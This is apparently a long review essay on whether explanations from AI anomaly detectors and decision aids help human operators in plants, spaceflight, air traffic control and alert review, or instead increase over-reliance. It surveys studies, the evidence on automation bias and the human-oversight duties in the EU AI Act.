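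The screen also shows whether a reading might come from a faulty instrument. This could help with the drifting thermometer, which produces the same score and bar chart as a failing bearing. Listing several candidates is also sensible, because different faults in a nuclear plant can have overlapping symptoms. But Cho and Lee have only designed and built the interface, so there is no evidence yet that it helps operators diagnose faults better.

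### What power plant operators wanted

Most of the research with real plant operators comes from EXPLAIN, an EU-funded project on explainable AI for industry. Its dashboard for a 900-megawatt power plant unit at Boxberg combines several of the explanations described earlier: similar past anomalies, signal contributions, and comparisons of actual and expected signals. It also lists the ordinary alarms that went off during the anomaly.

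In September 2023, Dix and colleagues showed the dashboard to operators and interviewed five of them for about 15 minutes each. The operators rated each part from 0 ("not helpful at all") to 4 ("absolutely helpful"). Among the explanations, all five gave their highest rating to the chart of signal contributions, because it would help them decide where to send a field operator. Most also gave their highest rating to the comparison of actual and expected signals.

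The operators liked the list of related alarms because they would otherwise have to search for the relevant ones by hand. The researchers had doubted that the list would add anything, since the control system already displays every alarm. Operators also have to look up a signal's normal limits in another part of the control system. Much of the dashboard's appeal therefore came from putting existing information in one place, which can save time even if it doesn't explain how the detector works.

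These results are all opinions. The dashboard ran on exported data, and the study did not measure whether operators found causes faster or dismissed more false alarms. The operators were less enthusiastic about a feature that let them mark an anomaly as false so that developers could retrain the detector. They worried that "chronic dissenters" would object to everything and teach the detector to stop reporting real faults. A misleading explanation could have the same effect if it persuaded careful operators to reject true alarms.

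### Why feature importance was not enough

EXPLAIN also tested a dashboard with 14 control room operators, eight from copper mining and six from paper pulp production. *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues, 2024) reports the interviews, and *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models* (Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports how the operators used the dashboard. The two papers describe the same sessions, so they aren't independent evidence.

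The model in this study forecasted a process variable instead of flagging anomalies. In the mine, this was the result of flotation, which separates copper from the rest of the ore, and in the pulp plant it was the Kappa value. The dashboard showed the forecast, the precision of earlier forecasts, a matrix of each sensor's importance to the model, and the sensors' readings over time.

Most operators did not understand the importance matrix at first glance. Once they did, it helped them decide which sensors to look at first. But those who knew less about AI often assumed that an important sensor was a cause. They were puzzled that the Kappa value was important for forecasting the Kappa value, although a model can reasonably predict the next readings from recent ones. In the mine, the matrix also included inputs such as the day of the month, which operators don't normally use and couldn't see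 the point of.

This misunderstanding matters because operators act on causes. A sensor downstream of a blocked valve may predict a drop in output very well, but adjusting the equipment near that sensor won't clear the valve. The word "importance" doesn't distinguish between predicting a problem and causing it.

Most operators also thought that the model adjusted the important features by itself to improve the results, and a few believed that it could change the process directly, for example by adjusting the chemicals used in flotation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that operators based these beliefs on their experience with existing automatic controls, and warn that such beliefs could make them passive. Some operators mistook the display of past precision for the range in which the process should stay. Even after the researchers corrected this misunderstanding, operators generally did not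 use the display to judge the forecast. This casts doubt on designs like Cho and Lee's, in which operators are supposed to weigh several diagnoses by their confidence levels.

Brorsson and colleagues then covered the forecast with paper and asked operators to predict it from the rest of the dashboard. Only two of seven operators in the pulp group and two of six in the copper group used the explanations. The paper gives group sizes of six and eight elsewhere, but by either count most operators didn't use the explanations. The others based their predictions on the sensors they normally rely on. In the mine, all eight operators had trouble finding the right information, partly because the dashboard lacked some of their usual sensors.

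The test gives better evidence than the interviews because it records what operators did, but it doesn't show whether those who used the explanations made better predictions. Operators who ignored the explanations may have been right to do so if their own method worked.

The operators were judging the charts for different purposes, so these results don't necessarily conflict with the high ratings at Boxberg. A Boxberg operator needs only a rough location to send a colleague to the right machine, and the colleague can find the cause on site. The copper and pulp operators had to understand why the model expected a particular value, and a ranking of sensors did little to help. The Boxberg operators were also rating how useful a chart would be, while the others had to try using one.

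To increase trust, Zhang and colleagues propose showing the variables that operators consider essential, even if the model gives them little weight. These readings could be useful as context, but presenting them as the model's reasons would be a mistake, because operators would be trusting the model for reasoning it had not used.

### Past cases as counterfactuals

The project's next prototype was closer to how pulp operators already worked. The screen had a target range for the Kappa value, set at 27 to 32 in the test. The software searched past data for situations in which the value fell within that range and selected the five most similar to the current one. The operator could then plot the sensor readings from any of these against the current readings and look for differences.

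Zhang, Methnani and colleagues call these cases counterfactuals, although the software doesn't search for the smallest change that would bring the value back into range. One advantage of using real cases is that the plant has actually run that way. But two situations with similar sensor readings can differ in other ways, such as the kind of wood in the digester, and copying the earlier settings might then make things worse.

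Five operators tried the prototype in February 2024. Four thought the combination of past cases and feature importance best helped them understand the forecast. When asked which explanation helped them decide what to adjust, three chose the past cases and one chose both. In practice, nearly all used the panel for comparing sensor readings heavily, and some relied mainly on the historical comparison despite preferring the combination in the survey.

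The operators also wanted to know when each past case had happened and what outside influences had affected the process at the time. These details would help them judge whether the case was comparable. As in the earlier evaluations, the results don't show whether anyone made a better decision. Even the opinions are less reliable because the prototype had errors in its sensor names and the researchers told participants to treat it as a mock-up.

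### What an assistant does without explanations

Spacecraft crews face a similar task with less help. Radio messages can take more than 20 minutes each way between Earth and Mars, so a crew there couldn't wait for mission control in an emergency. In *Effect of Explanations in AI-Assisted Anomaly Treatment for Human Spaceflight Missions*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2022) argue that an AI agent on board could be the crew's first point of contact.

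The same team had already tested Daphne-AT, an assistant that helps a crew detect, diagnose and treat faults. In Josan, Dutta and colleagues (2022), *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*, 12 people with science or engineering backgrounds each tried to resolve simulated faults in a spacecraft's life-support systems, five with the assistant and five without it. With the assistant, they resolved an average of 4.1 faults instead of 2.7, and their workload score on the NASA-TLX was 46 instead of 66.

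*Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment Lessons Learned and Path Forward* (Dutta, 2022) lists explanations among the features to test in a new version of the assistant. The improvement in the first experiment therefore probably came from the assistant's help rather than from explanations of it. The new version was also meant to update its diagnosis by combining the crew's observations with the sensor data. For example, an astronaut who felt air still flowing through a supposedly blocked vent could add evidence that the sensors had missed.

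The experiment also measured situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Participants rated their own awareness on the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), usually scored as

situation awareness = understanding − (demand − supply),

where demand is how much attention the situation requires and supply is how much attention the person has available. If an assistant lowers demand by three points, the score rises by three even if the person understands nothing more about the fault. The score therefore overlaps with workload.

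In a later account of the experiment, Josan, Dutta and Abbott (2024) report that total situation awareness did not change significantly, but the ratings for demand and understanding improved, so participants at least felt they understood the faults better.

### What explanations added

*Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of explanations separately from the effect of having an AI agent. Thirty people diagnosed anomalies with an agent that recommended a diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned each person an agent with high, medium or low accuracy. Each person worked with the agent in two sessions, one with explanations and one without.

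Dutta and colleagues found that people given explanations performed better, as measured by the number of correct diagnoses and the time taken, and reported more trust, situation awareness and confidence in their answers on questionnaires. They do not report that explanations reduced workload. Together with the earlier experiment, this suggests that an assistant can save a crew a great deal of effort, but that explaining its advice may save little more. The comparison is rough because the two experiments had different participants.

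The better performance is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that people became more critical of the agent. Agreeing more often can also raise the number of right diagnoses, even when the agent is often wrong. Suppose an agent diagnoses 100 faults and gets half right, and people who reject a wrong diagnosis find the true cause 40% of the time. If an explanation makes them ten percentage points more likely to accept any diagnosis, they accept five more right ones and five more wrong ones. They gain five correct answers and lose only two, because they would have got three of the five faults the agent misdiagnosed wrong anyway.

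With simple alerts, the same change would gain five correct answers and lose five, because anyone who rejects a false alert is right. Counting correct diagnoses therefore favours explanations that encourage agreement. It also does not measure the harm a wrong repair can do, which on a spacecraft may be worse than the harm from a delay.

### Why trust did not follow accuracy

The agent's accuracy affected performance, workload and confidence, but had no significant effect on trust or situation awareness. If people's trust had been well calibrated, those with the least accurate agent would have trusted it least.

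One possible reason is that the experiment was too small to detect a moderate effect of accuracy on trust. If the groups were equal, each had ten people, and the average trust of two groups would have to differ by about 1.3 standard deviations for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The comparison between sessions with and without explanations needed a change of only about half a standard deviation, because all 30 people took part in both.

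Another possibility is that people couldn't judge how accurate their agent was. Each person worked with an agent at only one level of accuracy, so they had no other to compare it with. Unless they found out which diagnoses were wrong, they would have had to judge the agent by whether its advice sounded sensible. Confidence did vary with accuracy, so people may have noticed that the task was harder without blaming the agent.

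If explanations raise trust in an inaccurate agent as much as in an accurate one, they worsen trust calibration for the people who most need to be careful. An average over all three groups can't show whether that happened.

The result for situation awareness has a similar explanation. People who have accepted a wrong diagnosis may feel that they understand the fault well, so they can score high on a self-rating questionnaire. They would do worse if asked which valve was closed or what the pressure would be in five minutes.

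### More detailed explanations and more experienced crews

In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026), participants used the assistant Daphne on faults whose diagnosis was either fairly clear or highly uncertain. Daphne gave a verbal likelihood for its diagnosis in one session, and a numerical likelihood with a detailed justification in the other. Participants did worse when uncertainty was high, but the detailed explanations helped most in those cases.

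This makes sense, because reasons are more useful to someone choosing between two almost equally likely faults than to someone facing an obvious one. However, the detailed version changed two things at once, so the benefit could have come from the numbers, the justification or both. Both sessions included some explanation, so the experiment can't show how either version compares with no explanation.

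*Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) compares types of explanation in a simulator where the situation changes as people work. It measures performance, workload, trust and situation awareness, and treats the explanation people prefer as a separate outcome. That separation is useful because preference and use can differ, as with the pulp operators, some of whom preferred a combination of explanations but mainly used one.

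Laboratory results may not carry over to trained crews. Daniel Selva, one of the researchers behind Daphne, discussed the assistant in an interview with the podcast network TWiT (2025). According to the programme's summary, Daphne showed big benefits in the laboratory but mixed results with experienced crews, with experience, trust and task complexity as factors. An experienced crew may already know the likely causes and have a familiar emergency chart to follow, which leaves less for an assistant to add.

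### Faster responses but less awareness of the plant

A study in a simulated control room shows that support can help operators act while leaving them less aware of the plant. In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) had 48 people, mostly students, run a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 possible alarms. All had an alarm list and on-screen procedures, and 25 also had a panel that named the fault and recommended what to do.

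The software behind the panel uses a probabilistic model of how the plant's parts affect one another. In one scenario, the nitrogen flow into a tank is too low even though the automatic control is on. The software therefore infers that the control has failed and compares the likely results of different actions. It recommends switching to manual control and setting the flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A second model, trained by trial and error in simulation, narrows this to 5.6. If its value falls outside the range, the software discards it.

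| Measure | Group with the panel, compared with procedures alone |
|---|---|
| Reaction and response times | Faster in two of the three scenarios |
| Total workload (NASA-TLX) | No significant difference |
| Frustration (one of six NASA-TLX scales) | Lower |
| Heart rate | Lower, but of borderline significance |
| Situation awareness, self-rated after each scenario (SART) | No significant difference |
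| Situation awareness, from questions during the scenario | Lower |

Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the panel reduced workload, but their evidence is weak. Total workload did not differ significantly, and neither did mental demand, time pressure or effort. Testing six independent scales at the usual 5% level gives about a one in four chance of finding at least one difference by luck. A safer conclusion is that people were less frustrated when they used the panel.

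The evidence that the panel reduced situation awareness is stronger. Mietkiewicz and colleagues interrupted people during the scenarios with questions about monitoring, planning and intervention, using the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM). People with the panel scored lower overall, and significantly lower on monitoring and intervention. The difference didn't appear in their own ratings, so they may not have noticed it. People who followed the procedures probably scored higher because they had to work through the fault step by step, which took longer but taught them more about it.

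*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) adds eye-tracking data from the same experiment. During a critical alarm, people with the panel looked at its suggestions more than at the procedures. They also opened fewer of the screens that show parts of the plant in detail. The abstract mentions increased situation awareness, but the group with the panel scored lower on it in the results, as in the first analysis.

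Abbas and colleagues also looked closely at six people who had the panel. One of them relied on the procedures instead and failed to control the plant, but still gave the AI a higher trust rating than another participant who had followed its suggestions and recovered faster. This is only one case, but it shows that someone can trust a system without relying on it.

The panel named the fault and recommended an action, so its recommendations came with a partial explanation. The experiment can't separate the effects of the recommendations from those of the explanation because it had no third group that received the same recommendations without being told the fault or any reasons. Participants who found the panel easier to understand tended to have higher awareness scores, but this may be because people who understood the plant well found the panel easier to follow.

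The rise in situation awareness that Dutta and colleagues found is not evidence that explanations would make up for the loss, because their participants rated their own awareness. In the formaldehyde plant, self-ratings did not show the drop that the questions revealed.

### Brain activity in air traffic controllers

*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating how an explanation affects workload. They studied 21 people at a French school for air traffic controllers. Eleven were experts with an average of 15 years' operational experience, most of them now instructors, and ten were students near the end of their training.

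Controllers had to keep aircraft from getting too close to one another, with suggestions from an AI system. The system starts with many possible sets of flight paths and scores each set by how long any conflicts last, how far the aircraft fly and how many turns they make. It keeps mostly the best sets, alters and combines them, and repeats the process. Controllers worked with either the AI's output alone or the output plus a heatmap, so both conditions included AI support.

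EEG recordings indicated lower workload with the heatmap among both experts and students. Participants also said they were more willing to use the AI when it came with a heatmap, and students expected the AI to have a larger effect on their work than the experts did. The study had only 21 participants, so it could have missed a real difference between experts and students.

The workload result differs from that of the spacecraft experiment, which did not report lower workload as a benefit of explanations. The studies used different tasks and measures, and a heatmap may be quicker to understand than an explanation of a diagnosis. Lower workload could also mean that controllers checked the suggestions less.

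Cartocci and colleagues describe earlier research in which explanations were most useful when controllers disagreed with the AI or had to document a decision. When the AI suggested what controllers already expected, an explanation was often unnecessary and could add to their workload. Showing explanations only on request would avoid this extra workload, but a controller who agreed with a bad suggestion would have little reason to request one.

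## When explanations increase over-reliance, and what has been tried against it

Operators can't check every alert, so they have to decide which ones are worth the effort. They have little reason to investigate an alert they find believable, just as an air traffic controller has little reason to look into a suggestion they agree with. A simple account of how they decide fits many of the results so far, but not all.

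### The cost of checking

A sensible operator checks an alert when

chance that the alert is wrong × cost of following a wrong alert > cost of checking.

Suppose an operator thinks an alert has a 10% chance of being wrong, following a wrong alert loses 100 units of time or money, and checking uses 8. The expected loss from skipping the check is 10, so the operator checks. If an explanation only reassures the operator, lowering the perceived chance of error to 5%, the expected loss from skipping falls to 5 and the check no longer seems worthwhile. A different explanation might name the one gauge to look at, so that checking uses only 3 units. The operator would then keep checking, even if the explanation also lowered the perceived chance of error to 5%.

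The difference adds up over 100 alerts, ten of them wrong, if a check always reveals the error.

| | Alerts checked | Cost of checks | Loss from wrong alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 100 | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Explanation that only reassures | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Explanation that makes checks cheaper | 100 | 300 | 0 | 300 |

The reassuring explanation gives the worst total but would do best in a workload study.

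The same reasoning applies to dismissing alerts. When most alerts are false, operators are tempted to dismiss them. Whether they should depends on the chance that an alert is real, and a misplaced highlight makes that chance look smaller than it is.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) tested a similar account from behavioural economics in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. When the task was harder, people who saw explanations used them and over-relied less than people who saw only the AI's predictions. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and over-relied more. Over-reliance also fell when people could earn a larger bonus for doing the task properly. People also gave up some of their pay to get an AI with more understandable explanations, which suggests that they noticed the effort it saved. The researchers conclude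 that over-reliance is at least partly a strategic choice.

A check is only worthwhile if it can reveal the error. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation. In the calculation above, a check that catches only half of all errors prevents an expected loss of 5 instead of 10. That is less than the 8 spent on checking, so an operator who knows this will stop checking. An operator can detect the drifting thermometer by reading a second thermometer, but not by studying the bar chart. The argument also fits the good results of the factory workers, who could compare a highlighted spot with a faultless board. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, go further and want developers to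 concentrate on verifying what AI systems produce instead of explaining it afterwards.

### Errors that nobody chose

Some findings don't fit the account. Manzey and colleagues nearly doubled the time it took to check an alarm, but participants checked about as often as before. The students in Skitka's flight simulator study underestimated their aid's reliability and could have checked it at a glance, yet they followed most of its wrong recommendations.

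Those students probably didn't decide that a glance took too much effort. The account describes deliberate decisions about effort, and making a check easier doesn't help an operator whose attention is elsewhere.

The student-support experiments that compared ways of presenting explanations suggest that people often pay little attention to them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* analyses data from 283 people who judged each case first, then saw the AI's suggestion and usually an explanation. In 45% of cases they spent less than five seconds on this second step. In one case the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation telling people to choose the obviously wrong answer, and 87% of those shown the explanation missed the instruction.

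The AI's suggestion matched people's first answer every time the hidden instruction appeared, so this was not necessarily carelessness. Across all the cases, people spent about 46% less time on the second step when the AI agreed with them. The account predicts this, because someone whose answer has just been confirmed expects to gain little by reading on. This is a problem for explanations in general, because when an operator and a detector make the same mistake, nothing prompts the operator to read the explanation that might reveal it.

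### Reasons that make the detector look competent

An explanation can reassure people simply by making the detector look competent. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in a task unrelated to anomalies. Online, 200 people judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, and could change their answer after seeing an AI's verdict. Of these, 102 also saw which features of the car had influenced the verdict. The model was 98% accurate in testing, but the researchers altered some of its input data so that it was right only half the time.

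Participants made an average of about one harmful switch, from a right answer to a wrong one, and 0.6 helpful switches. People who found the AI more transparent also rated it as more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome. These two ratings were each associated with more harmful switches, but not with significantly more helpful ones. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can cause automation bias through the same mechanism that is supposed to prevent it.

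The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because it concerns how transparent people felt the AI was. The correlation between actually getting explanations and making harmful switches was only 0.105, or roughly 1.1 harmful switches per person with explanations and 0.85 without. That difference could easily be due to chance. People also gave their ratings after all 12 tasks, so the ratings can't show whether people deferred to the AI because they thought it was competent or called it competent afterwards to justify having deferred.

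Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, found a clearer effect on behaviour. Their 218 participants read the CVs of six job applicants and rated how well each suited the job, from 0 to 100%. An algorithm's scores were accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five qualifications had affected each score.

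Hunsicker and colleagues made the bars for the wrong scores too negative as well. One chart showed an applicant's final grade as a strong disadvantage, although the CV showed it was above average. Comparing the two would have revealed the mistake. People who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who saw the scores alone, although the researchers had expected the charts to help people find such mistakes. The charts made no difference when the scores were right.

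The charts made people feel that they understood the algorithm better, but didn't raise their ratings of its competence or of their trust in it. This counts against the idea that explanations work mainly by making the system seem competent. A chart full of negative bars may instead have given people reasons to think less of the applicant. The finding came from an exploratory analysis, and only about 40% of the participants had ever selected job applicants. Still, it shows that people may not look for an error even when it is easy to find.

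The same danger exists wherever wrong reasons look right, as with the reasons Bono borrowed from similar emails or the suitcase parts that resembled guns. Absurd explanations are much safer, since the fraud analysts noticed that the placebo explanations were poor, and only sensible-looking explanations raised their confidence.

### A detector that is usually right

People have good reason to follow a detector that is more accurate than they are. Suppose a detector is right in 95% of cases, an inspector working alone is right in 80%, and the inspector cannot tell which of the detector's verdicts are wrong. An inspector who follows every verdict makes 95 right decisions in 100, but also follows all five wrong verdicts, which is an over-reliance rate of 100%.

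Fok and Weld distinguish two ways of judging such an inspector. Outcome-graded reliance depends on whether the detector was right in each case, so the inspector fails five times. The inspector does nothing wrong under strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether following the detector was the best policy given what the inspector could know. Most experiments grade by outcome, so their over-reliance rates include some decisions that more care would not have improved. A case counted as over-reliance is a failure only if a feasible check would have revealed the error.

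An accurate detector makes the remaining errors harder to catch, because people think each alert is less likely to be wrong. In the spam experiment, longer lists of features led people to accept more missed spam mainly when the model was usually right. Explanations add to the problem if they are as convincing for wrong verdicts as for right ones. For an operator with 119 alerts a day, five sixths of them false, the danger is smaller at first. It may grow if developers improve the detector without changing the explanations, because operators will have more reason to stop checking.

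Time pressure should have a similar effect. If other work is waiting, the burden of a check may rise from 8 to 12, and the operator in the first example then stops checking. The extra task in Manzey's fourth experiment changed how people handled alarms, but none of the experiments described so far compared the same explanations under tight and loose deadlines. Time pressure might make operators accept an explanation without question or skip it completely, and the account alone doesn't predict which.

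### Expertise, motivation and need for cognition

Expertise should protect operators, because an expert can often check an alert against the raw data in seconds. Ziadeh and Knoche found less automation bias in studies where experts did realistic work, but they also found that studies with similar levels of automation directly contradicted each other, and that too few studies tested the system's intended users. They also describe customisation bias, a risk that may be greater for experts. People who can adjust a model may trust it too much because they come to see its output as a reflection of their own knowledge. A controller who has spent a week tuning a detector's thresholds, for example, might be reluctant to believe its alerts are wrong.

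Motivation also affects over-reliance, as the bonuses in Vasconcelos's experiments showed. Many online participants lose nothing by following bad advice, whereas an operator may have to answer for an unnecessary shutdown, which is a reason to expect less over-reliance at work than in the laboratory. However, operators often hear nothing about an alert after they close it, and in those cases the consequences of a mistake have little influence on how they treat the next alert.

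Researchers have also looked for a personality trait that makes people check explanations. They usually study need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and measure it with a short questionnaire. One would expect people with higher scores to be more likely to examine explanations rather than simply accept them.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, found the opposite in data from two experiments on loan and job applications, in cases where the AI was wrong and showed low confidence. Among people with low need for cognition, 28% copied the wrong answer when they saw a general summary of the model or a rule, and 11% did when they saw feature attributions. Among people with high need for cognition, feature attributions raised copying from 17% to 24%. Perhaps people who enjoy thinking put more effort into making sense of the attributions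 and persuaded themselves that the AI was right.

This result needs to be replicated before anyone bases a screen design on it. It rests on 133 decisions and is barely statistically significant, and there was no comparison with people who saw no explanation. The reported percentages are also hard to reconcile with the published statistical model. For the job applications, the model's coefficients imply that feature attributions lowered copying from about 81% to 62% in one group and raised it from about 67% to 80% in the other. These changes are in the same direction as the reported ones, but the rates are several times higher.

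The full loan experiment, which supplied some of the same data, found no significant difference in accuracy or effort between people with high and low need for cognition. There is very little evidence to support using a personality test to decide which explanations to show operators.

### Whether the type of explanation matters

That loan experiment is also one of the few to compare four styles of explanation. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications each. One group had no AI, and another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its general accuracy. Each of the other four groups saw this information plus one style of explanation: similar past applications, feature attributions, a rule, or counterfactuals (altered versions of the application).

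No style significantly improved accuracy by the strict threshold the researchers had set. Counterfactuals came closest, but people found them harder to understand than feature attributions. In exploratory analyses, counterfactuals appeared to reduce mental effort when the AI was right and to improve decisions when it was wrong. The coefficients imply that they multiplied the odds of a right decision by about 2.4 when the AI was wrong and barely changed them when it was right. This pattern is desirable because it means people rejected more bad advice without rejecting more good advice.

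But each person saw only three wrong predictions, so the result for a group of about 48 people depends on about 144 decisions. Judging a loan also differs from reviewing an alert. Participants had little lending experience on average and could consult only the application, while a fraud analyst can look up the customer's history.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 studies from 27 papers in a meta-analysis, which should give a steadier answer than a single study. In every study, people chose from a fixed set of answers. Haag expressed the effects in standard deviations of people's scores.

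| Comparison | Average effect on accuracy | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations vs. no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations vs. AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Feature attributions vs. AI alone | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Examples vs. AI alone | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals vs. AI alone | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Nearly all the benefit of explained AI came from the AI rather than the explanations. If people's accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 equals about one percentage point. Even that may be an overestimate, because weaker studies reported larger gains. The average effect of explanations was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically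 significant.

Haag's meta-analysis found no significant difference between the types of explanation, but some single studies found clear differences. In some, examples were more persuasive than feature attributions, or people abandoned more of their correct first judgements with a conversational interface than with a dashboard. Much of this apparent conflict arises because the studies measured different outcomes. The meta-analysis covers only accuracy, which can stay the same while over-reliance rises, as in the loan experiment with the conversational interface.

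The ranges for examples and counterfactuals are also wide enough to include a modest benefit or a modest harm, so the meta-analysis can't show that the types are equal. It does fairly well rule out a large, general advantage for any one of them. The labels may be too broad to be useful. A heatmap that exposes a missing component and one that covers a faint shadow on a lung are the same type of explanation, but only the first lets people see the answer for themselves. For an anomaly detector, it is probably better to ask what an operator could check with an explanation than whether it is a bar chart or a counterfactual.

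### Making operators think first

People often accept advice without much thought, so some designers add a cognitive forcing function, a step in the interface that makes people think about a case before they can act on the advice. For instance, they may have to record their own judgement first. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues compared three such designs with ordinary explanations. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance more, but participants liked them less.

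Later results are mixed. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* cites one study in which judging first made people agree with the AI less often, and another in which it improved the joint performance of people and AI. In the experiment on students at risk of dropping out, however, people who judged first followed wrong predictions more often. Cau and Spano's review of earlier work mentions several other studies in which the gains from judging first may only reflect closer agreement with the AI, including when it was wrong.

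The quality of the first judgement may explain some of the disagreement. A controller who has read a normal pressure on the gauge can weigh that reading against the alert, whereas someone who has guessed whether a stranger will finish a degree has no comparable evidence and may readily accept the system's answer. If so, forcing should work best where operators have their own evidence to consult.

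In an alert queue, where operators already know the verdict, the software could still hide the explanation until they have noted what they see in the raw data. If that took 20 seconds per alert, it would add about 40 minutes to a day with 119 alerts. Limiting this step to alerts where a mistake would have serious consequences would save most of that time.

Matschak and colleagues suggest other safeguards, which they haven't tested, such as asking people to justify accepting the AI's advice and reminding them that the final decision is theirs. Having to write a justification discourages people from accepting an alert without checking it, but only if someone reads what they write. Some of the security analysts who had to explain their decisions in writing only repeated the name of the alert.

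### Showing uncertainty and opposing evidence

A confidence score is meant to help operators decide which alerts to check. Suppose, as before, that ten of 100 alerts are wrong, and that a reliable score divides the alerts into 50 with a 2% chance of error and 50 with an 18% chance. An operator who checks only the second group spends 400 on checks and loses 100 to the one error in the first group, for a total of 500, compared with 800 for checking everything. If the score doesn't predict errors, each group contains five, and the same policy costs 900.

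People respond to confidence scores. In Cau and Spano's loan experiment, high confidence multiplied the odds of agreeing with the AI by about 3.4, and people found those decisions easier. But they also followed high-confidence predictions that were wrong and rejected low-confidence ones that were right. The AI's stated accuracy was 83%, but it was right about only five of the eight applications shown, and its confidence scores were not calibrated. An earlier income-prediction experiment that they cite also found that people agreed more with high-confidence predictions, but it found no evidence that the scores made people more accurate.

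The main drawback of an uncertainty cue is therefore the work of keeping it calibrated. Even with a well-calibrated score, the system will in rare cases be confident and wrong, and the score makes operators less likely to look for these mistakes.

Another idea is to show evidence against an alert as well as for it. An alert about a hot bearing might note that vibration is normal and that a second thermometer reads 20 degrees lower. If explanations help by getting operators to check alerts, this idea is attractive because it gives them a reason to doubt the alert and a place to look. The results so far are modest. People hardly got better at resisting wrong advice when the scripted chatbot for loan applications also compared their own reasons with the AI's. Counterfactuals, which also direct attention to the other verdict, are more encouraging because they may have helped when the AI was wrong.

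Both methods get their opposing evidence from the model, which may provide little evidence against its own verdict when it has misclassified a case. Maintenance logs and independent sensors don't have that weakness, but somebody has to connect them to the alert screen, and two columns of evidence take longer to read than one. A balanced layout could also make a clear case look doubtful, so a trial would have to count the real alerts that operators dismissed.

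### Training on failures and revealing explanations in stages

Training and warnings did little against automation bias in Parasuraman and Manzey's review and in the baggage experiment. Showing operators the detector's actual mistakes might work better, because it teaches them what a wrong alert looks like. For example, when a drifting thermometer causes a wrong alert, its reading tends to rise slowly while neighbouring readings stay flat. Model cards apply the same idea in short documents that describe a model's training data and known weaknesses. Ziadeh and Knoche report that some studies found less automation bias with model cards and others found no effect.

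Practice with feedback does not reliably prevent over-reliance either. Everyone in Cau and Spano's loan experiment first judged eight applications and learned the right answer to each, but many still followed the AI's confident errors afterwards. Eight cases may be too few. Training on failures can also make people trust a tool too little, as in the simulated security task, where people who had noticed early errors kept overriding the tool after it improved. Training takes operators away from the queue and has to be repeated whenever developers retrain the detector, since a new version will make different mistakes.

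Staged disclosure shows a short explanation first and the rest on request. It keeps the screen simple and spares operators from reading reasons they don't need. The combined display that did best in the small study of security analysts used staged disclosure, but that study is too weak to show whether staged disclosure helps. Cau and Spano summarise an earlier job-screening experiment that offered explanations on request, in which no type of explanation significantly reduced over-reliance.

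The reason may be that people request explanations when something already seems wrong. If so, staging is a reasonable way to reduce workload but a poor safeguard against wrong alerts that look right. It can also mean that operators see few explanations at all, as happened with the analysts at Sandia, who rarely opened the ones in their folding menu. It might be better to show the evidence that the operator needs to check first, such as the plot of the flagged sensor beside its neighbours, and leave the detector's reasoning for the second stage.

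### What EU law will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the article calls automation bias.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU adopted a delay on 29 June 2026. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into products from 2 August 2028 (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). The amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, leaves the duties on human oversight unchanged (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

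Only some anomaly detectors count as high-risk. The later date in 2027 covers critical infrastructure, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, so a system used as a safety component in a water or electricity network could fall under the Act. In the Act's list of high-risk uses, the entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so many fraud detectors probably won't count as high-risk.

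Awareness of automation bias is also a weak standard, since many people in these experiments knew the system could err and followed it anyway. Matschak and colleagues warn that rules demanding more explainability may not be enough if explanations increase over-reliance. A provider could comply with such rules by adding a bar chart to every alert without knowing whether the charts lead operators to accept more false alerts.

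### A trial for one site

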